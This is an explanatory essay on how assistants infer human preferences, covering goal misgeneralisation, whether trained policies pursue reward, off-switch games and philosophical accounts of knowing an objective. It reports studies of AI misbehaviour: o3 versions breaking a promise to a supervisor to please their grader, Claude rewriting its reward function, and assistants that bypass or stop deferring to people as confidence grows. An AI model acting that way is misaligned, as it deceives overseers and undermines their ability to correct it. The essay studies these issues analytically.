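A choice of drinks shows how the two errors differ. Suppose someone who can't drink milk keeps choosing peppermint tea over a latte. A robot that considers only caffeine becomes increasingly sure that they dislike caffeine, and may bring a decaffeinated latte when they order black coffee. A robot that considers both caffeine and milk can't tell which one they are avoiding until they order black coffee, which shows that it is milk.

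Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one based on that order alone. A robot with the right features nearly always would, because almost any single order is the best choice for some θ. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well otherwise.

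The later paper *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) looks for the problem in individual corrections. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so it registers only that the push changed its distance from the table, and wrongly learns to move closer to the table. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how relevant each correction is to the features it knows, and learn less from corrections that fit those features poorly. This reduced unintended learning in a study with real people.

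*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that the robot knows about but the person neglected while teaching. The robot discards what it inferred about those features, asks the person to choose between movements that differ in them, and explains what to look for. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8 percent better than standard questioning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the inferred reward. The method still needs a list of candidate features that includes the right ones.

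A trained assistant has no list of features to check, but one that predicts the person's next action, as the Minecraft assistant does, could watch for repeated wrong predictions. This check would miss the assistant's mistake about the cocoa drinker at first, because a tea drinker would move the tea tin too. The prediction would fail only when the assistant had made the tea and the person poured it away.

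## What is the trained policy's objective?

When a trained assistant makes tea for someone who wants tea, its behaviour alone doesn't reveal its objective. It may have a *fixed aim*, that this person gets tea, which is the reward with θ set to its value for this episode. It may have a *standing aim*, that people get whatever they want, so that tea matters only because this person wants it. Or it may aim for a high *training score*, the number that the training program calculated from θ and averaged over thousands of simulated people.

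In training, all of these aims lead to the same drink, and their results differ only when something changes. If the person starts to prefer coffee to tea at noon, the fixed aim still favours tea, but the standing aim favours coffee. If a fault in the scoring program gives full marks for an empty cup, an assistant that aims for the score and knows about the fault will put out an empty cup, while the standing aim still requires a full one.

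An assistant can estimate θ accurately whatever its aim. The best policy derived earlier picks the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior. A saboteur who wanted to serve everyone the wrong drink would need the same posterior, but would pick the action with the lowest expected reward. The kitchen assistant that serves whichever drink leads by two reaches has a rough estimate of θ in its count, but it goes from "tea leads by two" to "serve tea" by a fixed rule. It doesn't have to represent people getting what they want, or an average over simulated people.

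*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant may know that she prefers video calls and still try to persuade her to go to a restaurant. Finding θ inside a network would therefore not establish the policy's objective.

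### Can a policy pursue a reward it never receives?

An influential argument from 2019 concludes that a trained policy can't be pursuing its reward. It distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but most people don't pursue reproduction for its own sake, or far more of them would donate sperm and eggs. Reinforcement learning likewise optimises a policy for reward, but the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which the training program uses only afterwards to adjust the weights. The argument therefore holds that training can at best give the policy an objective of its own that matches the reward.

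The match may not last beyond training. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may head for the door or for the red objects, since both tendencies would have earned the same reward in training.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents generally won't value reward above everything else, and that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping a network's computations than as a statement of which outcomes are good. Both claims are mainly about methods such as PPO, which Chan and colleagues used to train the slot-machine assistant. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the update strengthens the computations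 that led it to tidy up. The update can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot has never acted on such thoughts.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that when training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, training can't favour robots that pursue reward over robots that pursue tidiness.

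In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that reward and the task rarely coincide so exactly. Where they differ, a system that understands its situation well will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should come to favour that strategy. Other commenters doubted that this always happens, because training methods have other tendencies that can outweigh a small difference in reward, and an agent may never try the actions that would reveal the difference.

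How far Christiano's reply applies to an assistant depends on where its score comes from. In the kitchen, the training program calculates the reward directly from θ, so the score always matches what the simulated person wants, and a policy that pursues the score gains no advantage over one that tries to help. In CollabLLM, language models judged the conversations, so a policy that learned their quirks could score higher than one that only tried to help.

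### Information without access

An agent can pursue something it never observes, so it can pursue reward even though the 2019 argument is right that the reward is not an input to the assistant's policy. A doctor, for example, can aim for a patient's full recovery without ever hearing how the patient did after leaving hospital. The doctor needs information about what helps, and the assistant has such information from two sources. Its weights carry information about how reward depends on the drink and on θ, because training used the reward to adjust them. The person's reaches provide information about θ. Together these can determine the expected reward of every action. An assistant that works with the win-stay-lose-shift player can also reconstruct every past payout exactly.

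*When is reward ever the optimization target?* similarly argues that training methods with no model of the environment may still produce a network that has one, updates a posterior after each failure, and chooses actions that maximise reward. But the counting rule shows that a network can behave well without any of this.

So lack of access doesn't rule out the standing aim. It is a better reason to doubt that a small network aims for its training score. The slot-machine assistant, for example, has no input that could help it distinguish the payouts from the number the training program recorded.

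Language models, however, can read about how companies train them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its *grader*, the program that scores its answers in training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders value honesty. In the documents for another copy, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders value finishing the task. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

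| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often without any documents as with those in the first column. It mostly kept the promise only after learning from documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who cared more about finishing the task. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style questions, such as which quotation marks to use, when users or company leaders preferred something else. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

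A language model doesn't normally receive its reward as an input either, so this is good evidence that a policy can pursue reward without access to it. It is less clear how much the result counts against Turner. Højmark and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that models that cheat on tasks are exploiting badly specified tasks, which is different from pursuing reward. Turner also cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, but acknowledged a lack of experiments on models that choose actions because those actions maximise reward, without tampering with it. The o3 experiment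 comes close to filling that gap, and the late version of o3 behaved much as Christiano's reply predicts.

### Substitutes that score just as well

Training can also produce aims that nobody intended. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival predictions about what AI systems will pursue have the same justification, which is that an agent with any of the predicted motives would do well in reinforcement learning. In the kitchen example, one such motive is to make whichever drink the person touched last. If the simulated people always reach for the drink they want, an assistant with this motive gets a perfect score.

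To separate this substitute from the standing aim, we need a case in which the person's last choice isn't what they want. Suppose someone reaches for the tea, finds the tin empty and settles for coffee, and then a delivery of tea arrives. An assistant that copies the last choice would make coffee, while one that pursues the standing aim would make tea. But an assistant that makes coffee may instead have misread the person. A second task that depends on θ could help rule this out. If the assistant orders more tea for this person but still serves coffee, it has probably understood what they want without acting on it.

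Shah and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

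This agent received its past rewards as inputs, so it could have noticed its losses and searched for the right order itself, but it didn't pursue the reward. The late version of o3 pursued reward without receiving it as an input, so whether a policy receives the reward as an input is weak evidence about its objective. Part of the agent's training rewarded accurate predictions of its partner's position, which may have encouraged it to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues use "goal" for anything that a system's behaviour competently achieves, so they don't claim that the agent represents following as its goal.

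They suggest training with more varied partners. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured how much variety an agent needs. A simulated mouse earned reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually earned the reward. With standard training, the mouse still favoured the corner unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

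Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they hardly change the average score. In the kitchen, serving the wrong drink scores 6 points less than serving the right one. If copying the last choice fails in 1 percent of training episodes, it lowers the average by only 0.06, so a policy trained to within 0.06 of the best score may still copy the last choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

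They also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem. An adversary chooses the training mazes where the agent's regret (the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own) is largest, and the agent learns to minimise that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks more of those mazes. In the experiments, every version of this method worked in the corner task when only 1 percent of the original mazes had cheese outside the corner. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best achievable score.

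For an assistant, the adversary could choose simulated people instead of mazes. But it could choose only people the designers know how to simulate, and the designers would have to score even the unusual cases correctly. Some regret would also remain whatever the assistant did, because a person's actions don't always reveal θ.

### When the standing aim favours deference

An assistant with the standing aim often has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or let a person decide which of these it does. Suppose the action is serving tea, with the same rewards as before (1 if right, −5 if wrong), and switching off gives a reward of 0. Let p be the probability that the person wants tea. If the person always chooses correctly, asking first gives a reward of 1 with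 probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is p.

| Probability of tea | Serve at once | Switch off | Ask first | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16/17 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell explained that this incentive arises because the robot is unsure whether the action is good and the person's decision carries information about that. Neither condition would matter to an assistant with a fixed aim of serving tea.

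*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the result. The two players have exactly the same payoffs and play a single round, asking does not reduce the payoff, and the person knows everything the robot knows. Under these assumptions, the robot always defers to a perfectly rational person, but it may not defer to one who makes mistakes. If the person chooses correctly with probability q, the expected payoff from asking is pq − 5(1 − p)(1 − q). At q = 0.9, asking is better than serving at once only while p is below about 0.98. If people reach for the right drink 80 percent of the time, the assistant should therefore ask when tea leads by two reaches, but serve without asking when it leads by three.

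Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may act without letting a person decide, even a perfectly rational one, if it has information that the person lacks. In their example, an assistant has written code to delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its code suits, but they can't share this information. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

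| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average reward of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. To maximise the reward they share, the assistant therefore bypasses the person in half of all cases. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant knows nothing useful that the person doesn't. Otherwise, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

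### Does deference fade?

Once p is above 5/6, the gain from asking is 5(1 − p), so it shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. An assistant that has learned all it can from a person gains nothing by letting them switch it off. Critics of the approach worry that if the assistant is confident but wrong, the person may no longer be able to correct it.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put this objection to Hadfield-Menell, who replied that preferences may drift. For instance, if there is a 2 percent chance each night that a person's taste changes, an assistant that was certain yesterday has p = 0.98 today, and asking is again worth 0.1 more than serving. Hadfield-Menell accepted part of the objection, saying that if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is truly gone, the system arguably no longer needs an off switch. But if they may have missed relevant features,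 he said, the system should obey for a long initial period. He thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit, and he expects managing goals to matter at least as much as achieving them.

Other defenders of assistance games see nothing wrong in itself with an assistant deferring less over time, since good parents don't grant an angry toddler's every wish. In their view, optimising a fixed reward seems dangerous because we expect to get the reward wrong, whereas an assistant with the standing aim has a strong incentive to get it right. If it had billions of years to act, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning a single important fact about what people want. However, this defence works only if the assistant has the right model of human behaviour and the right set of possible rewards. Its proponents admit that nobody knows how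 to specify these, and that even a slight error might be catastrophic.

These replies also depend on the assistant having the standing aim. Designers could program that aim into a system that calculates a posterior and plans with it. But reinforcement learning constrains only what a policy does in training, where many policies that don't reason about people's wishes can do as well as those that do. An assistant that copies the last choice may also have learned to ask before serving, because asking raised its score. But it would have learned from its training episodes when to ask, so in an unfamiliar situation it might serve without asking, however uncertain the person's wishes were.

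## When can the agent be said to know that objective?

Suppose an assistant's standing aim is for people to get whatever they want. To know its objective in full, it would have to know both what the person it is helping wants and that its aim is to give them that. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires, but their accounts suggest four standards for deciding whether a system knows θ.

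- *Dispositional*: it acts as someone who knew θ would act.
- *Representational*: it has an internal state that carries information about θ, guides its actions and can be wrong.
- *Tracking*: its estimate would have been different if θ had been different.
- *Access*: it can report θ or use it in new tasks.

We can apply these standards to four systems. The *counting policy* serves a drink once the person has reached for it two more times than for any other. The *bandit assistant* is Chan and colleagues' slot-machine network, which receives a person's suggestions but never the payouts. The *Minecraft assistant* is AssistanceZero, whose θ head outputs probabilities for the blocks of the house. The *tea robot* is an ordinary agent that was rewarded for making tea in every training episode, so it has nothing to infer.

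### Acting like someone who knows

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way is a believer in the full sense.

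Dennett argues that this standard is strict enough to exclude a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the stance gives us no new predictive power.

If someone hides the tea, taking the stance helps us predict that the robot will search the cupboards. But for this prediction we only need to attribute to the robot a desire for tea and some beliefs about cupboards. Adding the belief that tea earns reward doesn't improve the prediction, and in this respect the tea robot resembles the lectern.

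Using the stance, we would also predict that the counting policy will wait after one reach and serve after two matching ones. But if the penalty for a wrong drink falls from 5 to 3, someone who knew the probabilities would serve after one reach, while the policy still waits for a second. The bandit assistant can fail in a similar way when it meets a person who learns differently from the one it trained with. The Minecraft assistant does better by this standard. When someone breaks one misplaced block, we would expect a helper who understood the plan to remove similar ones, and the assistant often does.

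Gilbert Ryle applied a related standard to skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing facts, and that no list of truths would turn a stupid chess player into a clever one. On the usual reading of Ryle, calling someone clever describes what they can do.

### A state that can be wrong

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines knowledge in terms of what causes a belief. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

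P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left if its reading makes this certain and it wasn't certain before. Someone knows that there is petrol left if this information causes their belief.

Dretske uses learning to explain how beliefs can be false when information, in this sense, can't. A child who sees examples of birds develops an internal state whose function is to indicate birds. If an aeroplane later triggers that state, the child has a false belief. In the philosopher Stich's summary, conditioning makes a state cause a movement because the state indicates something. A state with that role is a belief, "or at least a proto-belief".

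Reinforcement learning can work in much the same way. If a network learns the counting policy, training causes it to serve tea when tea leads by two, because that lead usually means the person wants tea. The count then guides the network's choice, sometimes to the wrong drink.

But the count is never wrong about the reaches themselves, so it may represent reaches rather than what the person wants. Dretske discusses a similar problem with a child who learns to recognise water. Every sample of water also contains oxygen, so we can use rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water, to test whether the child has learned to recognise oxygen instead. We can test the counting policy with someone who moves the tea tin aside to get the coffee, which the policy counts as a reach for tea. An assistant that learned to discount such reaches would more plausibly represent what the person wants.

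*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. We can also adapt them to the θ head.

- *Accuracy* means being right where we would expect the model to be right. Training penalised the θ head for giving the true blueprint a low probability.
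- *Coherence* means that beliefs fit together and extend to logical combinations. The θ head meets this only in part. If it gives stone a probability of 0.5 at each of two locations, the probability that both are stone could be anything from 0 to 0.5.
- *Uniformity* means that we can read the state in the same way across subjects. The θ head uses one format for every location and house, though it covers only houses.
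- *Use* means that the state helps determine what the model does. The θ head's probabilities guide the search, but the assistant built just as well without the search, when nothing used them.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects what a language model considers true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to do this, but whose accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

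Nobody has probed the bandit assistant, so we don't know whether it meets the representational standard. The tea robot doesn't meet it, because none of its states varies with what a person wants. Its weights do carry information about the reward its designers chose, since the weights would be different if the designers had rewarded coffee instead. But none of the robot's states has the function of indicating that reward, so none can misrepresent it.

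### Whether the estimate follows the fact

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, defines knowledge by what someone would believe if things were different. A person knows that p if

1. p is true,
2. they believe that p,
3. if p weren't true, they wouldn't believe it, and
4. if p were true, they would believe it.

The fourth condition requires more than the first two together, because it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one. Nozick illustrates it with a case in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. We hesitate to call this knowledge, because they would have believed the denials if they had seen them.

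Suppose a person who wants tea reaches for the drink they want 80 percent of the time, and the counting policy observes two reaches, both for tea. If this person had wanted coffee, they would have reached for tea twice only 4 percent of the time, so the policy does well on condition 3. It does worse on condition 4, because someone who wants tea reaches for it twice only 64 percent of the time. If the policy waits for ten reaches before deciding, these figures improve to 0.6 percent and 97 percent.

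Nozick's conditions require the belief to match the truth in all the closest situations, so chance errors may rule out knowledge. A looser standard treats tracking as a matter of degree, which we can measure by rerunning episodes with different values of θ.

With a win-stay-lose-shift player, the bandit assistant can track the best arm closely, because each of the player's suggestions reveals whether the last pull produced a reward. An assistant that merely follows requests may be right by luck. When the greedy person gives up on an unfamiliar arm after one failure, the familiar arm may happen to be better, but the same failure would have led the pair to it even if it were worse.

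The Minecraft assistant tracks the parts of the plan that the person's building has revealed. If the person has done nothing that depends on which roof they want, the assistant's estimate of the roof would be the same whichever one they wanted.

The tea robot would make tea even for a coffee drinker. However, if its designers had rewarded making coffee, training would have produced a coffee robot. Its policy therefore matches its reward because of training, not by accident, but the finished robot can't adjust to a different reward.

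### Reporting θ and using it elsewhere

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests the access standard. We might say that a simple thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its internal state ties that state to heat. Suppose we let the thermostat see people shivering, infer that the room is probably cold because it is in Winnipeg in December, and choose and buy fuel. Its state now has more sources and more uses, so it is much harder to interpret as being about anything except temperature.

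The counting policy's count has one source and one use, and would work just as well for recording votes. The bandit assistant outputs only its next pull. The Minecraft assistant partly meets the access standard, because people can print the θ head's predictions and the search can use them to plan. But the assistant can't answer questions about the house or order materials for it unless someone writes more code. An assistant that used its estimate to make tea, order more of it and answer a guest's question about the person's tastes would have much better access.

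An accurate report of θ isn't enough for knowledge, because the report may have nothing to do with how the system acts. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations with reasons that played no part in producing them. A system may also know θ without being able to report it. Dretske wanted a definition under which a frog or a dog could know things without giving reasons. We might therefore require access to θ only of systems that people need to question.

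The table summarises how the four systems fare.

| System | Acts as a knower would | Has a state that can be wrong | Estimate follows θ | Can report or reuse θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | Only in the conditions that suit its rule | Yes, though it may represent only reaches | Roughly, and better with more reaches | No, the count has one use |
| Bandit assistant | Often, with the kind of person it trained with | Unknown, because nobody has probed it | For the best arm, if suggestions reveal it | No, it outputs only pulls |
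| Minecraft assistant | Partly, including with new houses | Yes when the search uses the θ head, otherwise uncertain | For the parts of the plan that the person's actions reveal | Partly, since people can read the θ head |
| Tea robot | Yes when people want tea, but the belief adds no predictions | No, none of its states varies with θ | No, it would make tea anyway | No |

### Knowing an objective or embodying it

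Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Using his distinction, we can say that the tea robot knows how to achieve its objective without saying that it knows what the objective is, even if it earns the highest possible reward in every episode.

Ryle adapted a story by Lewis Carroll to make a similar point. A student understands the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and adding further premises doesn't help. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how", because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference rather than another fact.

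This means that every agent has to embody something. The Minecraft assistant's search calculates expected rewards from explicit probabilities for the house plan, but it follows the rule of preferring high rewards without consulting a statement of that rule. Likewise, an assistant could embody the standing aim of giving people what they want while representing what this person wants. The tea robot, by contrast, embodies its whole objective.

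The robot may not even "know how" to do its task. In an example by Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but hates the way she unconsciously taps on the cigarette packet. Susie reliably annoys him, but she doesn't know how to, because the tapping that annoys him isn't intentional. Many philosophers therefore hold that knowing how to do something requires the ability to do it intentionally. On this view, if the tea robot has no intentions, it has an ability but doesn't know how.

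Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction and argue that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, a swimmer knows that a certain way of swimming is one they could use, and knows this in a practical form that a lesson alone can't supply. Even if the robot knew how to make tea in this sense, that knowledge would not include the fact that tea is its objective.

### Is "knowledge" only a convenient description?

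Dennett argues that someone who could predict people's movements from physics alone might still miss real patterns in their behaviour. He imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while ordering 500 shares. They would miss such a pattern unless they noticed that many other movements would have placed the same order. A similar argument could answer a critic who says that words such as "believes" and "knows" merely save us the trouble of describing the network's calculations.

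In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes this idea more precise. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with a few dots out of place. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

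The counting policy contains a real pattern in this sense, because one short rule gives its decision after every possible sequence of reaches. But that rule is the counting rule, and calling it knowledge doesn't make it any shorter. The critic therefore has a good case against saying that the counting policy knows the objective.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests when talk of beliefs is more than a convenience. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The common factor is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By the same reasoning, if an assistant learned about a preference from reaches, remarks and half-finished cups, and used it to choose drinks, shop and answer questions, saying that it knew the preference would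 capture a pattern that no single mechanism explained. None of the four systems is that versatile, though the Minecraft assistant comes closest.

### When a false model gives the right answer

An assistant estimates the objective using a model of the person. That model is always somewhat wrong, so a correct estimate might be luck. Nozick discusses an example by Edmund Gettier in which someone has good evidence that a colleague owns a Ford, and concludes that somebody in the office owns one. The colleague doesn't, but someone else there does. The conclusion is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the person would have believed it even if nobody in the office had owned a Ford.

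But an agent with a false model can still infer the right objective without being lucky. Suppose an assistant sees someone reach for tea twice and infers that they want tea. It assumes that people reach for the drink they want 80 percent of the time, but this person does so 95 percent of the time. If they had wanted coffee, they would have reached for tea both times in only one in 400 episodes. The assistant's estimate therefore depends closely on what the person wants.

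Now suppose the person takes whatever is in front, and the tea tin is in front. If they want tea, the assistant will be right, but they would have reached for the tea tin even if they had wanted coffee. The assistant is right by luck, in the same sense as in the Ford case. A false model rules out knowledge when it makes the assistant rely on evidence that doesn't depend on θ.

Adams, Barker and Clarke (2017), in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, defend a similar test, on which a true belief is knowledge if the reasons for it wouldn't have held had the belief been false. They also accept other philosophers' arguments that reasoning from a false premise can sometimes produce knowledge. This supports judging the assistant by how its evidence depends on θ, not by whether every part of its model is true.

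Whether a correct belief is lucky also depends on the alternatives. Nozick discusses Henry, who correctly identifies a barn while driving through the countryside. If the area is full of papier-mâché imitations, Henry doesn't know that it is a barn, because an imitation would have fooled him too. The assistant has the same problem because the household's cocoa drinker moves the tea tin to reach the cocoa. When someone who wants tea reaches for the tin, the assistant correctly infers that they want tea, but it would have inferred the same thing from the cocoa drinker's reach.

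Adams and colleagues describe a more limited kind of knowledge that suits this case. A zoologist who can tell a zebra from a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, can know that an animal is a zebra *rather than* a zonkey. A child who can't tell them apart lacks that knowledge, but may still be able to tell a zebra from a giraffe. Similarly, the assistant may know that someone wants tea rather than coffee without knowing that they want tea rather than cocoa.

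### Knowing what someone wants without wanting it

An assistant that knows what the person wants might not have that as its goal, like the saboteur who serves everyone the wrong drink. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that true beliefs would help a language model that aimed to deceive as much as one that aimed to tell the truth.

Knowing θ is neither sufficient nor necessary for having it as a goal, since the saboteur knows θ but doesn't pursue it, and the tea robot pursues tea without representing it as the objective. The dispositional standard distinguishes the saboteur from a helper, because taking the intentional stance means assigning beliefs and desires together. The other three standards can't distinguish them when applied only to θ.

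Given this objection, the verdicts in the table cover only whether a system knows what the person wants, or which arm is best. To know that this is its own objective, a system would need a further state that represents the aim and could be wrong about it. None of the four systems is known to have such a state.

Language models come closer to knowing their objective. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, documents about what a grader rewards changed how often a version of o3 broke a promise. The model's beliefs about what earned reward therefore affected its choices, which the tea robot's beliefs could not do. However, the documents were invented, so the model acquired beliefs from them rather than knowledge. They were also about its grader, not about what a user wanted.

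### Being 80 percent sure

After seeing a person reach for tea once, an ideal assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting tea. The assistant doesn't yet know that the person wants tea, even if they do. Dretske compares such a case to drawing a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. If we know only what the bag contains, we don't know that the ball is red.

If knowledge is defined by a probability threshold, such as 0.9, the assistant can also know two things separately without knowing that both are true. Suppose two people each want tea with probability 16/17, or about 0.94, independently of each other. Each probability passes the threshold, but the probability that both people want tea is (16/17)², or about 0.89, which does not. The problem is worse in Minecraft. If the θ head assigned 99 percent probability to its prediction for each of 200 blocks, and the errors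 were independent, the probability that all the predictions were right would be only about 13 percent.

Dretske therefore requires certainty, but only given background conditions that we can treat as fixed. For example, we don't normally worry that a fuel gauge's spring might suddenly behave like putty. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone reaches for the wrong tin, however, that mistake is too likely to ignore. But if the assistant asks and the person reliably answers truthfully, the answer can turn a probable guess into knowledge.

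Adams and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of Sophia, who has a 99.99 percent chance of losing a lottery. She buys a cheap car because she believes she will lose. She does lose, but that isn't why she bought the car, since she would have believed the same if she had held the winning ticket. Likewise, an assistant with a posterior of 0.94 that a person wants tea serves it because the person probably wants tea, and it would do the same if the person didn't.

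Even so, the assistant may know how likely each drink is. One requirement is *calibration*, meaning that people want tea 80 percent of the times the assistant gives it a probability of 0.8. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest judging degrees of belief with scoring rules under which honest probabilities get the best average score. Under one such rule, the Brier score, an answer of x scores 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. When the true chance is 0.8, answering 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.80. The logarithmic penalty used to train the θ head is also lowest on average for honest probabilities.

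To know how likely a particular person is to want tea, an assistant must give probabilities that are calibrated and that change correctly with the evidence. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because if half of all people want tea, an assistant that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but learns nothing from anyone's behaviour.

An accurate model matters more here than it did for knowing which drink the person wants. An assistant that underestimates someone's reliability may still pick the right drink for good reasons, but it will assign that drink too low a probability. The counting policy doesn't determine a probability, because the same rule is optimal for a range of posteriors.

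Knowledge can also be partial because it covers only part of θ. Ryle held that we can partly know how to do something but can't partly know a fact. Carlotta Pavese has replied that someone can know part of the answer to a question, such as some of the people who came to a party. In the same way, the Minecraft assistant could know that a wall is stone without knowing anything about the roof, and the bandit assistant could know which arm is best without knowing how often any arm gives a reward.
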